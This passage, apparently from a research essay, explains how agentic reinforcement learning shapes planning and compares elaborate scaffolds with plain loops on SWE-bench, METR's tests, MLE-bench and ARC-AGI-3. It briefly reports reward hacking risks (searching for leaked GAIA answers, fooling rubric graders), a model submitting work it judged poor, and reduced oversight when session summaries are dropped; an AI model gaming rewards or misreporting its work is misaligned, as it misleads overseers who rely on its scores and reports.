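Training then changes the model's parameters *θ* in roughly this direction:

Σᵢ Âᵢ Σₜ mᵢ,ₜ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | everything before it)

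Here *yᵢ,ₜ* is token *t* of run *i*, and *π_θ* is the probability the model gave it. The gradient ∇ points towards parameters that make the token more likely. A positive advantage therefore makes every token the model wrote in that run more likely in the same situation, and a negative one makes them all less likely. The full algorithm also averages over tokens or runs and limits how far a single update can move the probabilities.

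The factor *m* is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for text a tool returned. Without it, the update after run 1 would also train the model to produce the museum's web page. The model still reads the page, since it is part of "everything before it". RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* teaches this masking as a normal part of training with tools.

The same training also covers planning, because the model writes its plans as text. When the model in run 1 wrote that the date looked doubtful and that newspapers might settle it, those words received the same +1 reward as the final answer. Over many tasks, the model becomes more likely to check a suspicious date, even though no developer wrote a rule about dates.

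This is a crude way to assign credit. If run 1 included two pointless searches, they also received +1. Such errors average out only over many runs. Suppose half of all runs check a second source and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest don't check and succeed 40% of the time. The average advantage is then +0.2 for checking and −0.2 for not checking, though any single run scores about +1 or −1. The need for many runs helps explain the scale of these experiments. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used 16 tasks per training step, eight runs per task and 300 steps, or 38,400 runs.

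If every run in a group fails, or every run succeeds, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already solve some of the time.

### Practice on very small datasets

In machine-learning engineering, the agent receives a dataset, writes code to train a predictive model on it, checks the score and tries again. Each attempt can be slow. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per code execution on ordinary tasks. At that speed, four runs of 20 turns each on a single training task would take more than four hours if they ran one after another.

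The team at Meta traced the delay to the size of the datasets. Their system, SandMLE, uses language models to turn 60 existing competition tasks into new ones with only 50 to 200 examples each. One task about recognising animals in photographs became a task about classifying road damage in blurred pictures. Execution time fell to 14 seconds, which cuts the four hours to about 19 minutes. The team trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 848 such tasks with GRPO, in groups of four runs, using a plain loop called ReAct.

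They then tested the models on 22 real competitions from MLE-bench, counting the competitions in which a model would have earned a medal against human entrants. They also ran the two larger models in AIDE and AIRA, more elaborate scaffolds that the models had not trained in. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of competitions.

| Model | Scaffold | Medals before training | Medals after training |
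|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 66.9% over a fine-tuned baseline amounts to two extra medals, so no single row is strong evidence. Still, the direction is fairly consistent, and no row got worse. The 14B rows don't fit the expectation that training will replace scaffolding, because the untrained model in AIDE won more medals than the trained model in the plain loop. By contrast, the 30B model after training won twice as many medals in the plain loop as in AIDE.

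MLE-Dojo, a larger test with 62 tasks, scores each agent by its rank against human competitors. Training raised the 30B model's score from 29.1 to 38.6 in a scaffold called MLE-Agent, but it raised the 14B model's score in AIDE only from 37.7 to 37.9.

Zhou and colleagues also trained models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on the 60 original tasks, but these models were much more brittle than those trained by reinforcement learning. In MLE-Agent, the 30B imitation model produced a valid submission on only 17.7% of tasks, down from 71.0% before any training, while the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 83.9%. The imitation model had far fewer tasks to learn from, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

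Another option is to keep a hand-written division of labour and train the models inside it. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) tested this with several fixed workflows, including voting, an orchestrator with workers, and a generator paired with an evaluator that requests revisions. Training improved every workflow, but a model trained alone and then placed in the same workflow did as well or better in the voting and orchestrator designs. The generator and evaluator were the exception in one training setting, where they learned a joint revision strategy that the model trained alone did not. This somewhat supports training a single model first and adding roles later, except where the roles have to respond to each other.

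### Rewards, and somewhere safe to practise

As in driving, this kind of training needs a score that a computer can calculate and a setting where mistakes do no damage. Web research suits it because the agent mostly reads.

Developers can build practice environments for other jobs, but it takes work. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used agents to invent office tasks, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket, and to write a program that checks each result. Each run took place in its own isolated container. Zhou and colleagues kept 912 of their 1,200 synthetic tasks, including 64 for validation, after discarding those whose data, scoring code or thresholds didn't work.

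Pass-or-fail scoring often gives the model too little to learn from. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave partial credit: up to 0.1 for using the required format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and up to 0.6 more for passing the human median and each medal threshold. When they rewarded only the format and a gold medal, the 30B model won three medals instead of six, no better than before training. The weights reflect a developer's judgement about what matters, like the penalties in an old driving planner. With these weights, a valid, properly formatted submission scores 0.4 even if it beats almost no one.

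A score based on the outcome can also reward a bad method. If run 4 in the museum example had guessed 1911 without opening a newspaper, it would still have received +1, and training would have made guessing more likely. That is one argument for judging the steps as well as the answer. The agent might also look up the answers instead of working them out. OpenAI discovered that the answers to GAIA had leaked widely online and blocked several sites so that deep research could not find them during the test. A model that found such a page during training would learn to search for more of them. Similarly, a report graded against a rubric can get a high score from the grading model without being right.

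It is also unclear how well these agents learn to recover from mistakes. Tobin argues in TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025) that training on multi-step tasks makes recovery easier. Yu and colleagues found that error recovery remained weak in their own 30B model after reinforcement learning on 343 tasks. The model had already learned from a stronger model's runs, and the reinforcement learning raised the share of ClawEval tasks it solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%, but the share it solved at least once only from 52.1% to 55.9%. The training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. Their model is far smaller than OpenAI's and had few tasks to learn from, so both accounts could be right.

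### Models that get used to their scaffold

During training, a model also learns its scaffold's tool names, result format and method of shortening a long history. Some of what it learns may therefore work only in that scaffold. Evidence from 2026 suggests that skills carry over to other scaffolds, but incompletely.

Bai and colleagues tested this most systematically. They divided a scaffold into five parts (system prompt, tool interface, presentation of results, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. They trained some models in one scaffold and others in 18, chosen so that every pair of versions appeared equally often. Both groups trained for the same number of steps. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of the GRPO-trained models in Claude Code, which none of them had trained in.

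| Model and test | Untrained | Trained in 1 scaffold | Trained in 18 scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ClawGym-Bench | 33.90 | 38.96 | 45.37 |
| Qwen3-4B, JobBench-Easy | 6.78 | 5.79 | 14.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, PinchBench | 32.74 | 40.95 | 51.47 |
| Qwen3-30B, ClawGym-Bench | 37.56 | 46.02 | 49.62 |
| Qwen3-30B, JobBench-Easy | 7.04 | 10.05 | 14.20 |
| Qwen3-30B, PinchBench | 51.48 | 50.25 | 59.78 |

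Training in one scaffold usually helped in Claude Code too. In two of the six rows, the model did slightly worse than it did without training, though a drop of about one point could be chance. Training in 18 scaffolds did better in every row.

Yu and colleagues trained their model in a plain loop and in three larger scaffolds, including Codex. They found that training carries over between similar scaffolds, and that some scaffolds are much harder to learn than others, with simpler ones being easier. Other results leave open whether training carries over. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Pi, Lam and colleagues trained a 32B model on recorded runs, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 3.4% to 27.4%. They used the same scaffold, Terminus 2, for training and testing, so the gain may include some familiarity with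 it.

Large developers have started to train models in a variety of scaffolds. In its report on *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi warns that training in a single scaffold may tie a model's strategies to that scaffold. Xiaomi considered using several commercial scaffolds, but their parts are too entangled to vary one at a time, so it built many small ones with interchangeable parts.

A model trained in one elaborate scaffold may have absorbed the planning and still do worse without that scaffold's tools and prompts, which gives its developer a reason to keep them. Training across many scaffolds should weaken this dependence but hasn't removed it so far. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model to solve tasks in its original scaffold that it had previously solved only in variants of that scaffold. The model still outperformed the alternatives in Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, but scored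 lower in both than in its original scaffold.

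## Coding agents: elaborate scaffolds tested against a plain loop

If training has taught coding models to plan their own work, an elaborate scaffold should no longer do much better than a plain loop running the same model. Several groups have tested this by changing only the code around the model.

### A shrinking gap on SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, an agent gets a bug report from a real software project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Most published scores are for a subset of 500 issues called SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, reported scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the reported range was 73.2% to 77.6%, and a scaffold of about 100 lines scored near the top. The gap between scaffolds seems to have shrunk from 20 points to about four.

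These scores don't come from a controlled experiment, and the later range mixes two models. Scores also get closer together as they near the benchmark's ceiling, because a scaffold can only help with issues that the agent would otherwise fail, and strong models fail few. In the earlier range, the worst scaffold failed on 66.4% of issues and the best on 46.4%, or 30% fewer. In the later range, the best failed on 16% fewer issues than the worst. By this measure the advantage roughly halved, while the gap in points shrank by more than three quarters.

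The highest achievable score is also well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 issues, so an agent that writes correct code without knowing the tests could score at most about 84%. Leaving those issues out, the best scaffold avoided 40% of the worst one's failures in the earlier range and 42% in the later one, so its advantage did not shrink. This correction is rough, because OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which could help them pass a faulty test.

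A gap of four points is also close to the margin of error, which is nearly four points either way for a score of 75% on 500 issues. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* that developers usually report SWE-bench Verified scores without a margin of error, and that 46% of the issues come from a single project, the web framework Django.

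Their own experiment also raises the possibility that models have partly learned the routine of SWE-bench itself. They tested seven open models, which other teams had trained for this kind of bug fixing, on four other coding tasks without a scaffold. The models did worse than their counterparts without that training in 18 of 28 comparisons. Training raised OpenHands LM 32B's score on SWE-bench by 30 points but lowered its score on repairing a single broken function in Django from 47.4% to 13.9%, partly because the model sometimes ignored the instructions. The models tested have at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest models may generalise better. But a tiny scaffold's good score on SWE-bench doesn't show that it would do as well on other programming work.

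*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) cites a study by Sghaier and colleagues of 35 releases of coding scaffolds. With the model held fixed, the study found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench. This fits the view that work on scaffolds now brings little, though new releases can also add useful features that SWE-bench doesn't measure.

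### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran a more direct test in February 2026. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Some readers doubted these figures because METR mostly uses its own general-purpose scaffolds. They expected models to do much better in Claude Code and Codex, whose makers have put far more work into them.

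METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop, using Claude Opus 4.5, and compared Codex with its own scaffold, Triframe, using GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR used a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and counts how often each scaffold comes out ahead. A share near 50% means the data favour neither. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

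Only the Opus test compares an elaborate scaffold with a plain loop. Although Codex may have more than a million lines of code, METR describes its control flow as a simple loop much like ReAct. Triframe is more elaborate: before every action, one sub-agent gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated one. The GPT-5 result therefore leans slightly towards more scaffolding, but too weakly to count for much. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct.

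The most important caveat is that METR's agents worked alone, whereas developers usually check on Claude Code or Codex and redirect it. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, though no user was present. A scaffold that is no better than a plain loop when the agent works alone may still be much better when it works with a person, and METR's test could not detect that.

In one of the transcripts METR read, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, judged its solution poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists, and METR suspects that the model put too much weight on completing the list. This is only one run, but it shows how a prompt meant to help with planning could hinder a model that can already plan.

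METR checked whether Claude Code had simply run out of tokens. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary result. METR still thinks small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve both products.

### From chat to a coding session

Brilliantov and colleagues at EPFL and Apple ran the most thorough comparison. They used MLE-bench, the set of machine-learning competitions on which Zhou and colleagues had tested their trained models. Every agent had the same graphics processor, 12 processor cores and time limit. The team rebuilt the common kinds of scaffolding in one codebase and tested them step by step, mostly with the open-weight model GLM 5.2. They measured how often each agent would have won a medal and what share of human entries it beat (its percentile).

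They began with a chat scaffold. The model receives a description of the competition and a summary of the data, and replies with a complete program. The scaffold runs the program and returns any error message, and the model tries again. The model never sees the data directly and can't test anything until it has written the whole program.

In the next version, the model works in a folder that contains the data. It can read files, write code and run small experiments before the one full training run the instructions allow. Both versions have six hours to produce one set of predictions.

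This change had by far the largest effect of anything Brilliantov and colleagues tested. The strong open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 improved dramatically, and even Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B benefited. But a shell and a file system are also part of the scaffold, and the strongest models still depended on code that connects them to something they can act on, so the experiment doesn't show that scaffolds in general no longer matter.

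Models also had to be able to use the coding environment to benefit from it. The preview versions of DeepSeek V4 gained almost nothing from it, while the final versions clearly gained. The team hypothesizes that the difference comes from extra post-training on coding-agent work, the same kind of training that lets a model absorb planning, but the two sets of models may also differ in other ways.

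### Search code, one long session and teams of agents

With the coding environment in place, the team extended the time limit to 24 hours and added code that decides which earlier attempt the model should work on next. The simplest option, called Best-of-N, starts from scratch every time. Chain always refines the latest attempt, and Greedy refines the one with the best score. UCB1 also gives some credit to attempts that the agent has hardly explored. It picks the attempt *n* with the highest value of

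R(n) = rank(n) / (N − 1) + 0.75 · √( ln(N + 1) / (k + 1) )

Here *N* is the number of attempts so far and *k* is the number of attempts built directly on *n*. Ranks start at zero for the worst score, and *n* is ranked by the best score that it or anything built on it has reached.

Suppose there are five attempts. Attempt A has the best score, and three refinements of it did worse. Attempt B, which started separately, has the second-best score, and the agent has not refined it. A gets 4/4 + 0.50 = 1.50, and B gets 3/4 + 1.00 = 1.75. Greedy would refine A a fourth time, but UCB1 would refine B.

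This sort of rule is central to many published scaffolds for machine-learning competitions, but it made little difference here. The team then deleted the search code and let the model work in one 24-hour session, with a short message telling it to continue whenever it stopped. They call this version Malena. Finally, they added other agents to Malena. The table shows how each change affected the medal rate with GLM 5.2. If an interval includes zero, the data don't show whether the change helped or hurt.

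| Change | Effect on medal rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 instead of Best-of-N | +5.3 | −1.1 to +11.8 |
| UCB1 instead of Greedy | 0.0 | −5.7 to +5.7 |
| UCB1 instead of Chain | +1.1 | −5.7 to +8.0 |
| One long session instead of Best-of-N | +11.9 | +5.6 to +18.6 |
| One long session instead of UCB1 | +6.6 | +0.4 to +12.9 |
| Long session, plus encouragement to use sub-agents | −10.5 | −22.0 to +1.0 |
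| Long session, plus two parallel copies | −3.3 | −14.9 to +8.2 |
| Long session, plus two parallel copies that exchange messages | −22.4 | −33.7 to −10.8 |

The first five rows cover 29 competitions, and the last three cover 14 chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. No search rule was significantly better than another, and deleting the search code raised the medal rate. The gain over UCB1 is only just significant, and the two did not differ significantly in percentile terms, but there is no sign that the search code helped.

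Part of the reason seems to be how the scaffold chooses a final answer. It has no access to the real test scores, so it takes the submission with the best score on the agent's own validation data. If one session tests its model on easy examples and gets 0.95, while another tests a better model on harder examples and gets 0.90, the scaffold will choose the worse model. With Best-of-N, such mistakes lowered the result by 6.8 percentile points compared with choosing the best submission in hindsight. Malena lost only 1.9 points, probably because one continuous session tends to keep the same validation data.

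The agents that exchanged messages also lost medals by choosing the wrong submission. They produced a medal-winning submission in 53.0% of runs, but the submission with the best validation score won a medal in only 33.3%. The three copies also had to share one graphics processor, so these results are evidence against simple teamwork on fixed hardware, but little evidence about teams with more computing power or a better way to pool their findings. Brilliantov and colleagues leave more sophisticated coordination to future work.

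The lack of a significant gain doesn't rule out a real one, because the team ran each competition only three or four times at 24 hours. The interval for two parallel copies still includes a benefit of eight points. Extra scaffolding did produce one clear gain, though only in the six-hour sessions. Adding six extras at once, including time reminders, a search tool for pretrained models and rules for validation, raised the medal rate by 5.0 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.4. No single extra produced a significant gain in medals with GLM 5.2, so it's unclear which ones were responsible.

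### Four published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested four published systems, because their own version of tree search might be worse than a scaffold that its developers have refined for months. They ran the systems as released, apart from bug fixes and a few changes to settings. MLEvolve runs a tree search in which each step is a single reply from the model. Arbor has a coordinator that keeps a tree of ideas and hands them to other agents to try. AiScientist lets the model choose its next step, but gives it special tools, sub-agents and running logs. ScienceFlow runs one or more workers that explore in parallel.

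The table gives medal rates, in percent, on 30 competitions with 24 hours each. The team did not run every combination.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 26.7 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 | – | 20.0 | 22.2 | – |

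Malena, a small scaffold, had a significantly higher medal rate than the published scaffolds in seven of the 13 comparisons and a significantly lower one in none. With GLM 5.2, it beat AiScientist, the best of the four published scaffolds, by 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9).

Malena's lead varies a lot between models, though. Arbor tied with Malena on Kimi K3 and was slightly but not significantly ahead on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Malena's lead over Arbor and AiScientist is largest on GLM 5.2, the model its team used for most experiments, so some of that lead may come from tuning.

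The team tried to be fair to its competitors. In one check, on ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals when the model reasoned for as long as possible before each reply. With a medium setting, it won medals in 25% of runs because it could complete more than three times as many search steps in the same 24 hours. The team used the medium setting in its main comparison, but other untried settings might also help the published scaffolds.

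Gemma 4 31B is the clearest exception to the pattern. With it, MLEvolve beat Malena by 10.5 percentile points (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although the difference in medals was not significant. In MLEvolve the model only writes one program at a time, and the scaffold's code controls the search, which may suit a model that is poor at managing a long job. Brilliantov and colleagues also suspect that Gemma loses important details over 24 hours because its context window is smaller. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an untrained 14-billion-parameter model also won more medals in an elaborate scaffold than in a plain loop. A developer who wants to use a small, cheap model may therefore still have good reason to write the search code.

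Competition problems have public solutions that a model could have memorised, so the team compared Malena's code with 1,350 real solutions and found no sign of copying. It also ran 40 tasks from NatureBench, in which an agent has eight hours to beat the published result of a recent paper from a Nature journal. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. With both models, the intervals for Malena and AiScientist overlap heavily. MLEvolve may have been at a disadvantage, because NatureBench counts the best score an agent receives and MLEvolve requested a score half as often as the others.

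All these comparisons give the agents equal hardware and time, but don't equalize the amount of text the model processes. With GLM 5.2, a Malena run cost about $12 in model fees, compared with about $2 for AiScientist, because Malena resends one growing history at every step. The difference hardly matters when the GPU costs $24 to $85 a day. For an agent whose main expense is the model, such as one that handles refunds, splitting the work into shorter sessions could save a lot of money even if it doesn't improve the results.

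### What the small scaffold kept

Malena's records show how the model managed without search code. In one run, on recognising individual whales from photographs of their tails, it settled early on a two-stage program and spent the rest of the run replacing parts of it, raising the image resolution and combining models. Across several competitions, it used a balanced range of techniques at first and concentrated on further performance gains towards the end. This resembles MLEvolve's hand-written schedule, which explores early and refines the best attempts later.

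For these tasks, models have therefore absorbed the work of deciding what to try next, in the strict sense that developers can delete the code for it without apparent loss. The scaffold no longer included a hand-written search procedure, but the model could still write one when it needed it. During a competition on detecting eye disease, GLM 5.2 wrote a program to compare up to 324 combinations of models.

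Malena still has a hand-written tool that reports the remaining time and hardware load, another for running jobs in the background, and a register of submissions. Removing both tools lowered the medal rate by 8.9 points (interval 1.7 to 15.9). Removing only the background-job tool did no harm, so the drop probably came from losing the time reports. A model's weights can't contain the current time, however good the model becomes. But adding automatic reminders of the elapsed time lowered the medal rate by 10.6 points, perhaps because they distracted the model.

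The scaffold also limits what the agent can do. It accepts only commands on a short list, stops programs that are about to exhaust the computer's memory, and hides the real test scores. The list gives little protection because it includes Python, and a Python program can delete files or contact other computers unless the sandbox prevents it. In the chat scaffold, every program passes through the developer's code before it runs, so the developer can easily check it there. In a coding session, the model starts programs itself, so the developer has to put the check around the shell or the sandbox.

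Deleting the search code also removed a useful record. Each session in the search versions had to end with a document describing the solution and the reasons for it, because a later session might have to build on it. Malena's instructions dropped this requirement. A reviewer can still read the full history of a 24-hour session, but no longer gets a short account of each attempt unless someone asks for one. Brilliantov and colleagues measured performance, not oversight, so their medal rates don't reflect this loss.

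### Evidence that scaffolds still matter

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's performance depends on how well the model and the scaffold fit together. It cites SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold whose developers substantially improved SWE-bench results by redesigning how the model interacts with the computer, without changing the model. This result is consistent with the large effect of the coding environment on MLE-bench, and is stronger evidence for careful work on tools than for search trees or teams of agents.

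CORE-Bench seems to offer stronger evidence against the plain loop. It tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. One model reportedly scored 42% with one scaffold and 78% with another. If those figures are right, the 36-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even on a test with only 40 tasks.

A gap of this size is compatible with the MLE-bench results, where GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of runs with Malena and 24.4% with ScienceFlow. A bad scaffold can waste much of a model's ability. The two CORE-Bench scores don't show whether the better scaffold won because it had more orchestration, better tools or fewer restrictions, or because the model had trained in a similar one. To find out, someone would have to move these features from one scaffold to the other, one at a time.

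Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue instead in *ReCreate* that each scaffold lets the same model solve different problems. They compared five leading open-source scaffolds, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 issues were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best scaffold missed 37 issues the model could have solved.

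They don't report how much the results would vary across five runs of one scaffold, and that variation could explain most of the pattern. Suppose a scaffold always solves 50 issues and solves another 135 half the time. On average it solves about 118 per run. Over five runs, it would solve about 181 issues at least once and only about 54 every time. These totals are close to the real ones, even though all five runs used the same scaffold. The partial overlap is therefore poor evidence that different scaffolds suit different issues. However, a run with 147 solved issues is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the best scaffold's lead is probably real. GPT-4o is also much older than the models in the MLE-bench study, so scaffolds may have had more weaknesses to make up for.

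Hao and colleagues built ReCreate, a system in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads the records of an agent's attempts and rewrites the agent's scaffold. The agent runs on the smaller GPT-5-mini. Across 13 sets of tasks, the rewritten scaffolds averaged 66.2%, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative. The gains were larger in mathematics and data science than in bug fixing. On SWE-bench issues from Django, ReCreate scored 60.2% and the best alternative 59.2%. On those from SymPy, a mathematics library, the scores were 63.6% and 61.8%, a difference of one issue.

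In one of their examples, agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the evaluator with an empty file. A small improvement to the scaffold, a reminder to check the file before submitting, raised the success rate by more than two percentage points because the evaluator now received fixes the model had already written.

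## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with two kinds of memory

Most of the comparisons between coding scaffolds changed several parts at once. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for AI, ran a narrower comparison on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. It used the same model and games and mainly changed how information passes from one move to the next. The model's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%.

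### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, according to the benchmark's technical report, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player therefore has to experiment to find out what each key does and how to win. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, so an agent that has lost what it learned at the start will struggle on later levels.

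Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people. For each level it completes, the agent gets

S = (h/a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent used and *h* is the number a fairly efficient human player needed. The ratio *h/a* stops counting above 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count. The agent can reason or run programs between moves at no cost to its score.

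Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. An agent that completes the first three in as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%, so a low score can come from inefficient play as well as from failure to understand the game.

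ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the Semi-Private set, to test commercial models, and keeps 55 more for a competition. Scores from different sets aren't interchangeable. In April 2026 ARC Prize said the public games were easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy says they are harder than the Semi-Private set.

The official test originally used the same short prompt for every model and no hand-made scaffold. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build general scaffolds while looking at only three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that a hand-made strategy can make a model look very capable on the games it suits without making the model better at unfamiliar ones.

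### GPT-6 Astra, tested twice

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. In the Standard scaffold, the model writes its own notes, and the code carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter instead uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

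The scores and costs below are all for the Semi-Private set and come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
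| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The adapter was cheaper in every row, and its best run cost 28% less than the best run with the Standard scaffold. On games that Astra solved with both, including public ones, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens. The adapter's best run still works out at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. But at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

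With the Standard scaffold, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort, though oddly the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. With the adapter, the best and worst scores differ by only about three points. ARC Prize runs each test once, so the order of the adapter scores may well be due to chance.

In the last and most informative row, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard scaffold. If the setting does what its name suggests, that run produced little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain in that row probably came from how the adapter keeps and shortens the rest of the conversation. This is an inference, because ARC Prize hasn't published a run with only one of the adapter's two features.

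ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard scaffold compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. The adapter shows how well a model plays when it uses the memory its maker designed for it.

Much of the press coverage compared scores from different scaffolds. It set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard scaffold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison too. With the Standard scaffold for both models, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

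### What GPT-5.6 Sol lost between moves

OpenAI had already looked into Sol's low score in July 2026, when its engineers ran the model on the 25 public games, first with the official scaffold and then with two settings from OpenAI's own products switched on. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

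The first setting is retained reasoning. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool, and the official scaffold discarded it after every move. Sol could still read a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning that led to them. Suppose that on move 12 it works out that a grey block slides only while the player stands on a red cell, plans three moves to test the idea, and presses "left". On move 13 it can read that it pressed "left", but unless it put the idea in its notes, it has to start again from the picture. OpenAI noticed that Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. With its reasoning retained, it spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies.

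The second setting, compaction, replaced what OpenAI calls rolling truncation, in which the official scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One board has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 boards fit, and fewer if some moves produce several frames of animation. After a few dozen moves, Sol could lose the boards from the tutorial level, where the game's rules were easiest to discover. A compaction summary can keep the rule about the grey block in one line and drop the boards. Truncation also leaves the context window nearly full for much of the game, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

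OpenAI describes the two changes as successive improvements but publishes only their combined effect. It also has a commercial interest, since the same post recommends its newer programming interface to developers. ARC Prize's test of Astra is better evidence for the direction of the effect, because ARC Prize ran it on private games.

The July result is weaker evidence that Sol was better than its rivals. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers a comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models' scores are for different test sets. Sol scored 38.3% on the public set, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Opus 5 on the Semi-Private set. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older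 type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, the official scaffold was less neutral than it appeared.

### Settings from training, with no knowledge of the games

The weights stayed the same in these comparisons, so the gain comes from the scaffold. But neither setting contains a rule, strategy or hint about any game. This makes them different from a scaffold like Duke's, which raised the score on one game but not on another.

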